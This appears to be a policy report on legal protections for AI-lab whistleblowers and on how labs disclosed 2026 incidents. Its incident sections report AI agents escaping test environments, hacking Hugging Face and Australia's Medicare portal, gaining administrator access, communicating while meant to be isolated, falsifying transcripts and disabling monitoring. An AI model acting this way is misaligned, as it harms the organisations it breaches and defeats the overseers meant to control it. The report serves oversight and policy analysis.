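If the lab moves Ruth off the testing team two weeks after her report, she has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have moved her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief before the case ends if there is reasonable cause to believe the lab violated the law. In deciding, it must consider whether the lab's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order.

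If Ruth wins, the court can order the lab to pay her legal fees. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failures such as a lab not following its safety framework, but those penalties don't cover retaliation.

Sophie Luskin, who studies technology policy at Princeton, thought the protections fell short overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), but welcomed the secure channel and the requirement to tell employees about their rights. Luskin wrote before anyone had used the protections. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports the office has reviewed, which should provide the first official evidence of how often AI employees use the law.

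### California's older law, and New York and Illinois

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of a state or federal law or rule. They can report to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for lab staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) note that this includes violations of SB 53. The programmer who saw the model break into a server could therefore report a skipped safety review, even though SB 53's special protections don't cover him. But section 1102.5 would not protect him for reporting a danger that broke no rule.

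New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects current and former employees, and independent contractors, who reasonably believe that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report it to a supervisor or a public body, but must usually try to inform the employer before going to a public body. The law also protects people who refuse to take part in such a practice.

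Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states, but Illinois has had a similar rule since January 2025, when it extended its Whistleblower Act to good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers. An engineer in a lab's New York or Chicago office may therefore have better protection than Ruth for reporting a lawful but dangerous use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will add safety duties, and employees can report breaches of them.

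### The rules in the European Union

In Europe, an employee's protection depends mainly on whether she reports a breach of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Kodama and Chen write that from August 2026 the EU Whistleblowing Directive gives enforceable protection to people who report such breaches, if EU law governs their contracts. Employees can report internally or to a public authority. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, takes reports through an online tool.

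The AI Act requires the developers of those models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to deal with a dangerous ability could be a breach. But Kodama and Chen quote a definition that excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A lab could argue that this excludes Ruth's checkpoint. She could answer that her colleagues already use it for ordinary work, and it's unclear which argument would win.

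OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the act. Meta declined to sign. Signatories promise not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, provided those people have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The promise covers dangers as well as breaches of the law, but an employee might find it harder to enforce than the directive.

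The directive protects people who go public under the conditions OpenAI lists in its policy. One is that an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time, normally within three months, or six in justified cases. That is a reasonable period for investigating fraud, but Ruth's colleagues would be using the model throughout. An employee worried about a running model would probably have to rely on the exception for an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, and show that she had reasonable grounds to believe there was one. Her disclosure would still have to concern a suspected breach of EU law.

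### Securities law and Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic began marketing its shares to the public in November 2026. Companies that sell shares to the public come under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act may protect their employees when a report about AI also concerns securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Employees can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.

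The Dodd-Frank Act gives employees of private companies some protection if they report possible securities violations to the SEC. That is why OpenAI staff could complain to the SEC in 2024, when the company had no public shareholders. When a company goes public, the main change for its staff is that the law also protects them if they report suspected fraud to a manager first.

If a listed lab tells investors that its unreleased models cannot reach outside networks, and Ruth has logs showing that one can, she could reasonably suspect that the lab has misled investors about something important. If the lab had instead told investors that its models might escape and attack other companies, the same logs would be much weaker evidence of fraud. Securities law protects investors from being misled, so a lab can satisfy it by describing a danger accurately, even if it continues the dangerous work.

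### The federal bill

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would protect workers nationwide who report danger. The bill had five other sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs. They could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to act, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member of Congress.

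The bill would protect an employee who reports a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone acquire an advanced AI system, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers this last category the bill's most important contribution, because an employee wouldn't have to identify a broken law.

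The standard is much lower than SB 53's threshold. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read "substantial and specific" as requiring a catastrophe. Ruth could point to a model that broke into a realistic network in seven of ten attempts and argue that it could do the same to a hospital, without predicting a billion dollars in damage. She would find it harder to report a specific danger from the design document, because she only suspects that its training method produced the skill, whereas somebody can run the model and show what it does.

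In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by AIWI, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that this wording would require an employee to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. Ruth's employer, for example, could point to its existing monitoring, which her manager already thinks is enough.

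Gitau and colleagues somewhat overstate the burden, because the bill protects conduct that an employee "reasonably believes" is a violation. Ruth could be wrong about the monitoring and still qualify. But the bill might not protect her until her second complaint about the break-in, because when she first tells her manager, the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond and so hasn't failed to. Deleting the phrase would solve this problem too.

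Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the Secretary did not issue a final decision within 180 days. She would have up to six years to sue. However, the bill's complaint procedure comes from an aviation law with a 90-day deadline, so waiting longer than that to complain could jeopardize her claim.

If she won, she would get her job back and double her lost pay, plus interest and compensation. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for two years would receive $1.2 million for lost pay, before interest. That may not cover her equity. Sayidali and colleagues put the vested equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI at nearly $2 million, and Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly. They also want it to cover threats to a worker's visa, which could frighten a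 foreign engineer more than losing her salary.

### Attempts to pass it, and rival bills

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500.

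*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in favour of the Act. But wider negotiations on AI safety were going badly. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that senators might fail to introduce a joint bill before the November election.

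Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Grassley's bill would have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Three of the original sponsors of Grassley's bill are Democrats, which should help its chances.

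The main rival to Grassley's bill began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Sayidali and colleagues say it includes whistleblower protections, but they prefer Grassley's. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

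Under SB 53, California's attorney general can receive Ruth's warning and sue for a penalty if the lab has broken the act. The act does not let the office order a lab to stop using a model simply because it is dangerous. That power would make her report more useful, since protection from retaliation keeps her in her job but doesn't ensure that anyone acts on what she reports.

### Whether federal law would replace state protection

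Grassley's bill contains no clause displacing state law, so Ruth could use it alongside California's protections. The draft Great American AI Act, by contrast, would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) records objections from labour groups and AI safety advocates.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the federal government would take over the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. That would put SB 53's whistleblower provisions at risk because they apply only to frontier developers, and SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it covers all employers and doesn't regulate model development. But if SB 53's safety duties disappeared, California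 employees would have fewer violations to report unless federal duties replaced them.

By December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A stricter state whistleblower rule might survive under that version, but lawyers could dispute whether a rule with a higher danger threshold and faster court orders is stricter overall.

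President Trump has also tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge those they considered onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so employees can still rely on SB 53 unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

### Ruth's report under each law

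Suppose Ruth works in California and knows of no broken rule, but reasonably believes that the model her colleagues use could break into other companies' networks. The table shows whether each law would protect her as she tells more people. In the New York and EU rows, she has the same job in those places.

| Law | Her manager | A government authority | An outside evaluator | A journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
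| SB 53 | Yes, if the danger reaches the catastrophic threshold | Yes, on the same condition, if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
| Section 1102.5 | No, because she suspects no violation | No, for the same reason | No | No |
| New York's section 740 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, usually after she has tried to inform the lab | No | No |
| EU directive | Only if she also suspects a breach of EU law | Only if she also suspects a breach of EU law | Usually no | Only with a suspected breach and the conditions for going public |
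| Sarbanes-Oxley, if the lab is listed | Only if she also suspects fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Same condition, if the authority is federal | No | No |
| Grassley's bill, if Congress passes it | Yes, if she reasonably believes the lab has failed to respond appropriately | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |

The answers change if Ruth discovers that a colleague skipped a review required by the lab's published SB 53 framework. Section 1102.5 would then protect a report to her manager or to a government agency, and SB 53 would protect her even if the danger was far below the catastrophic threshold. So she should read the framework before estimating how many people the model could hurt.

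The biggest gap in protection is for disclosures to an evaluator. METR's researchers at Anthropic could understand Ruth's logs much faster than most officials, and Anthropic allows its staff to talk to them. But that permission is not legal protection. Anthropic can change the terms or claim that an employee exceeded them, and none of the American laws in the table lists an evaluator as a recipient.

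Evaluators have a similar problem. A METR researcher who discovered that a lab had misreported a test result would not be the lab's employee. Gitau and colleagues think Grassley's bill would not protect her, because evaluators often work with a lab through a partnership rather than a paid contract. Their proposal would cover anyone a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

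Congress and the courts have closed a similar gap before, in Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower section. According to two senators who wrote that section, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. Naming evaluators in an AI law from the start would be easier than adding them later.

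Gitau and colleagues also want to protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This would help an employee whose regulator ignored her. But the EU's conditions are a safer model if Congress pairs them with a rule about what employees may disclose, so that Ruth could give a journalist her test score but not her logs.

### Trade secrets

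The trade-secrets objection companies raise when lobbying is weak against existing laws, because these laws mostly protect reports to managers and officials. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. It also requires the attorney general to strongly consider trade secrets before sending a report to another agency, and to leave trade secrets out of the annual summary.

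A tip can still reveal more than it needs to. If Ruth sent the attorney general the whole design document, she would disclose a valuable training method, when the test results might have been enough. Section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets, so a lab could discipline her for disclosing one. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives her immunity if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it may not protect her if the danger she reports breaks no law.

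A new law could extend this immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers. Until one does, an employee has good reason to describe what the model did and leave out how the lab built it.

### National security

A report about an advanced model could also help a foreign government. It might reveal which lab has the best cyber model, where the weights are or which protections failed. An attorney general's office that collected such reports would be an attractive target for spies. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict the labs' summaries of internal risks to people who need them, but it doesn't set an equally specific rule for employees' reports to the attorney general. The law should set one, and the attorney general's office could begin by asking for a general description before accepting any logs.

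This argument supports protecting the information properly, but it doesn't justify keeping it from every authority. The federal government is responsible for national security, and it can't respond to the theft of a model checkpoint if employees are afraid to report it. Grassley's bill specifically protects reports of security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI.

The law protects employees less when the government is the customer. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If Ruth worried about an intelligence agency's lawful use of the model, she could not rely on SB 53's protection for catastrophic risks. Grassley's bill has no similar exclusion, but it protects only lawful acts, so it wouldn't excuse giving classified information to someone without clearance.

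### Frivolous reports

Employers also worry that protection will encourage baseless complaints. An employee who expects a bad performance review could report a danger the week before and then call the review retaliation. This tactic would become more attractive under Gitau and colleagues' proposal that courts presume any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

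The existing tests filter out many of these cases. SB 53 requires reasonable cause, and Grassley's bill requires a reasonable belief. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, stresses that an employee would not have to prove that anyone broke a law. But a suspicion that no reasonable colleague would share wouldn't be enough. A lab with dated records of an employee's poor work could show that it would have taken the same action without the report. SB 53 requires clear and convincing evidence for this, so a lab that kept no records might lose a case it deserved to win.

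The law can protect a report without requiring anyone to believe it. Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports a year, only two of them serious, and an expert needs two days to check each one. The checks would take 80 working days, or about a third of one person's year. That is worth the time if either serious report leads to stopping a dangerous model, but the regulator has to employ someone who can read a test log.

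## What companies disclosed about incidents with unreleased models in 2026

An attorney general's office would depend less on tips from people like Ruth if labs reported dangerous events themselves. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed incidents involving their AI models, including some models the public could not use. Most disclosures came weeks or months after the incident.

### The incidents and their dates

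A dash in the table means the date is uncertain.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company learned | When the affected party or government heard | When the public heard | What forced the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July | Probably pressure after the Hugging Face attack |
| Google incident | May | – | – | September | – |
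| An OpenAI agent accessed Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack; Australia's prime minister made the breach public |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face discovered it first | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| An OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes, according to California | – | By 25 September | OpenAI disclosed it while already under scrutiny |

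Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI did. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates its discovery to 20 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, says OpenAI claims to have learned what its agents had done only after Hugging Face told it. If so, OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect an attack by hundreds of its agents.

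Anthropic disclosed its breaches nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the breaches dated back to April, so the public did not hear of the earliest for at least three months. Google confirmed its incident in September, about four months after it happened. ITPro writes that the Hugging Face attack led to a wave of similar admissions. The order of events fits that explanation, although a company may also need months to find an incident in its records.

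The number of incidents a lab discloses is a poor measure of its safety, because it depends on how hard the lab has looked. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported in October that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with its own models. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, which is reassuring only if it searched its records as thoroughly as OpenAI did.

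OpenAI was much quicker to disclose an incident in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) described OpenAI's account of the incident on 20 September, which the company published within five days. But California alleges that the training run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the problem, until human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK. If the allegation is true and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms covered this run, the teams took four times as long as the rule allowed.

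### The delay in warning Australia

The Medicare breach is the best documented of these cases because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending accessed the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of old test and training runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

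The usual dates are 18 June, in American time, and 10 September, in Australian time. Measured in either country's time, the gap was 83 days, not 84. OpenAI failed to notice the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling Australia.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. A lab does need to confirm a breach before reporting it, but OpenAI could have sent two sentences in August that named the portal and the date and promised more later. Services Australia could then have examined its own records and fixed the weakness. Instead, the portal stayed vulnerable for another month. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written.

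OpenAI also sent its warning at 2.42 am to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Australia was responsible for that part of the delay, though a phone call to a senior official would probably have shortened it. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

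OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Kwon apologised on 6 October and said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026). He also said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

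### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the Hugging Face attack, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July and then twice more, for six days in all. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

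OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the researchers focused on the last week of that period. They could not examine earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for preventing another attack. They also could not examine events after 13 July, when agents broke into OpenAI's own computers and gained administrator access.

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research's chief executive, thought that later break-in was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

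Within those limits, the team found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that ran without its usual safeguards against hacking.

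Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had read little of the evidence themselves. If three people worked 14 hours on each of the six days, they had about 12 minutes per transcript. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. So the team gave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the researchers sometimes missed for a while. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The team saw no sign that the agents had lied about what they read but could not rule it out.

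The researchers estimated that their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications that the agents had made as experiments, and the team could not rule out larger changes that left no trace. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore estimates, though missing records are unlikely to have made a small attack look large.

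OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The researchers wrote that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model, which readers would need to know to judge why the model behaved as it did. The team also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

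OpenAI said that the collaboration set an important precedent. The company shared evidence with outsiders, which no lab was required to do, and twice extended their visit at their request. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said they learned some of the most important facts only on the sixth and last day. A longer visit might have changed their account again.

METR had asked companies to go further by logging all such incidents and letting independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and study their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in a report that May, so it had reason to treat the Hugging Face attack as part of a wider problem.

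### California's complaint against OpenAI

In August, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* described a coalition of 15 states that wanted answers about the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. On 16 November he filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI's foundation and its main company.

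California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped their test environment. The state argues that this conduct broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

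OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported 27 such incidents when the state sued, according to IBTimes UK. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew about only about a third of them. A loss of control need not involve an attack, so the higher figure is not a count of organisations that OpenAI's agents hacked.

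The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A regulator that knows how many incidents there were but not what happened in them can't tell whether any were dangerous.

OpenAI said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Its spokesman said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. He also cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*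 (2026). In these statements, OpenAI contradicted the charge of stonewalling in general terms but didn't dispute the figure of 80 or explain which records it withheld.

OpenAI has a reasonable complaint about incentives. Bonta cites OpenAI's own publications against it, including an October report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and a lab that never searched its records would have less to admit. But this is a reason to punish labs more heavily for concealing incidents than for finding them, and California's allegations include concealment.

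The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalty would total $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending each day on its review. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more than the fine. No court had ruled on the allegations by 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

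### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia complained after the Hugging Face attack that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. No general federal law requires it, but California and the European Union already have reporting deadlines, which Kodama and Chen summarise. The European deadlines come from the Code of Practice.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
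|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | An incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
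| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

From January, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The EU code also asks for an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reports must explain the root cause, which OpenAI's redaction left partly unexplained in the Hugging Face case.

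SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers loss of control or theft of model weights that results in death or injury, a catastrophe of the kind the law describes, and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke deception. An agent can therefore break into a foreign government's website without triggering the reporting deadline. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it in California only if the agent had deceived the company to defeat its controls.

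These rules require labs to report to regulators, which are the Office of Emergency Services in California and the AI Office in Europe. A lab could meet every deadline in the table without telling the organisation whose systems its agents had breached. The simplest improvement would be to require labs to warn that organisation too. If OpenAI had been required to warn Services Australia within 72 hours of 12 August, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

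California's reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so it would not have helped during the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. A lab that rarely checks its logs can stay within the law while its agents do damage, so a reporting rule also needs a monitoring rule. Australia is considering mandatory reporting and could require monitoring as well.

### Warning governments before an incident

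Ruth's model has attacked only a mock network, so her lab has no incident to report. The closest existing reporting requirement is the quarterly summary to California. If her lab sent its summary the day before she ran her test, the state might not learn the result for another three months.

On 29 September, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would require the Defense Department's largest AI suppliers to notify it within 72 hours of any information, incident or development that presents an acute national security risk, as The Vanguard USA (2026) reported. The Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees in Congress. "Development" could plausibly include a dangerous ability discovered in testing.

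The bill would cover companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if the company or the developer of a model it uses had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years. A lab that sold nothing to the Pentagon would not have to warn it, even about an equally dangerous model. The bill also leaves "acute" open to interpretation, and a company might delay a warning until it was certain. The bill was still in committee in October, and like Grassley's bill, it will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it.

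A lab's own threshold would be a clearer trigger for reporting. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and confirmed 25 days later that it had. A law could require every lab to notify a government agency as soon as it could no longer rule out that a model had reached its highest threshold. Officials could use the time before confirmation to warn hospitals and power companies to fix known weaknesses, without learning how the model worked. Labs would send some false alarms. A lab might also raise its threshold to avoid reporting, so someone outside the company would need to approve the threshold.

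### The embedded evaluators promised in September

A company's reports contain only what it has noticed and chosen to include. On 12 September Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. The two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Accenture has the staff to do the work, but its large commercial partnership with Anthropic means it has more to lose than METR does by criticising the company.

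The METR team arrived at Anthropic in October and had company computers and office space. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators published. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three levels of access the company now plans. At the lowest level, evaluators examine a narrow question and need approval to publish. At the middle level, they get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some details. The highest level adds access like an employee's, which only METR had in October. SecureBio was then at the lowest level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

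OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November, the day California sued. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing models during training. It will publish its discoveries, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

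OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can also, in many cases, approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which staff they meet. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees.

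OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to much broader access a month earlier, so OpenAI had at least one example to follow even though the field is new.

Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, show how the difference affects someone like Ruth. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its case. It can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The confirmation rule sensibly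 protects against one employee's mistake, and the right to disclose a refusal stops OpenAI from suppressing a claim in secret.

The rule about conversations is harder to defend. If an OpenAI employee who has not been approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantial with them. Ruth could explain her seven break-ins directly to the METR team at Anthropic, but at OpenAI, unless she was on the approved list, the company would learn that she wanted to talk before Apollo heard what she had found. OpenAI had dismissed three employees a month earlier over their dealings with an outside tester, so she might well decide not to approach Apollo.

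## Resignations, open letters and dismissals in 2026

The October dismissals caused the year's loudest argument about dissent, but employees at several labs had been objecting since the winter. Some resigned, one sued, more than a thousand signed a letter, and others spoke to reporters anonymously. Few of them revealed anything confidential, which limited their legal risk but left outsiders little to check.

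### January to June

In January OpenAI dismissed a safety executive. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases in which insiders spoke through journalists, briefly mentions the dismissal as the "adult-mode firing", named after a planned version of ChatGPT that would allow sexual content. AIWI doesn't record what the executive objected to or what reason OpenAI gave, so its entry is weak evidence of retaliation. Under the reporting policy OpenAI adopted the same month, a good-faith worry about harm from such a product would count as an AI safety concern.

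On 9 February an Anthropic researcher announced that he was leaving, partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves". An OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Outsiders can tell from such departures that someone with inside knowledge is worried, but it's much harder to tell whether a particular model is dangerous or the researcher dislikes the company's general direction.

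That month OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a group of seven it had created in September 2024, and made the team's leader its "chief futurist". AIWI notes that this was the second dedicated safety team OpenAI had dissolved in under two years, and records no result other than bad press.

In another February case, a single anonymous source told The Information that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team reportedly gave it news articles, and it searched for employees who had seen the leaked information. Such a search can quickly narrow down who might have talked to a reporter. Suppose an article draws on three documents, and one employee in twenty has opened each. If people opened them independently, a company of 6,000 would have, on average, fewer than one employee who had opened all three (6,000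 × 0.05^3 = 0.75). Colleagues tend to open the same documents, so the real list would be longer, but it might still fit on one page.

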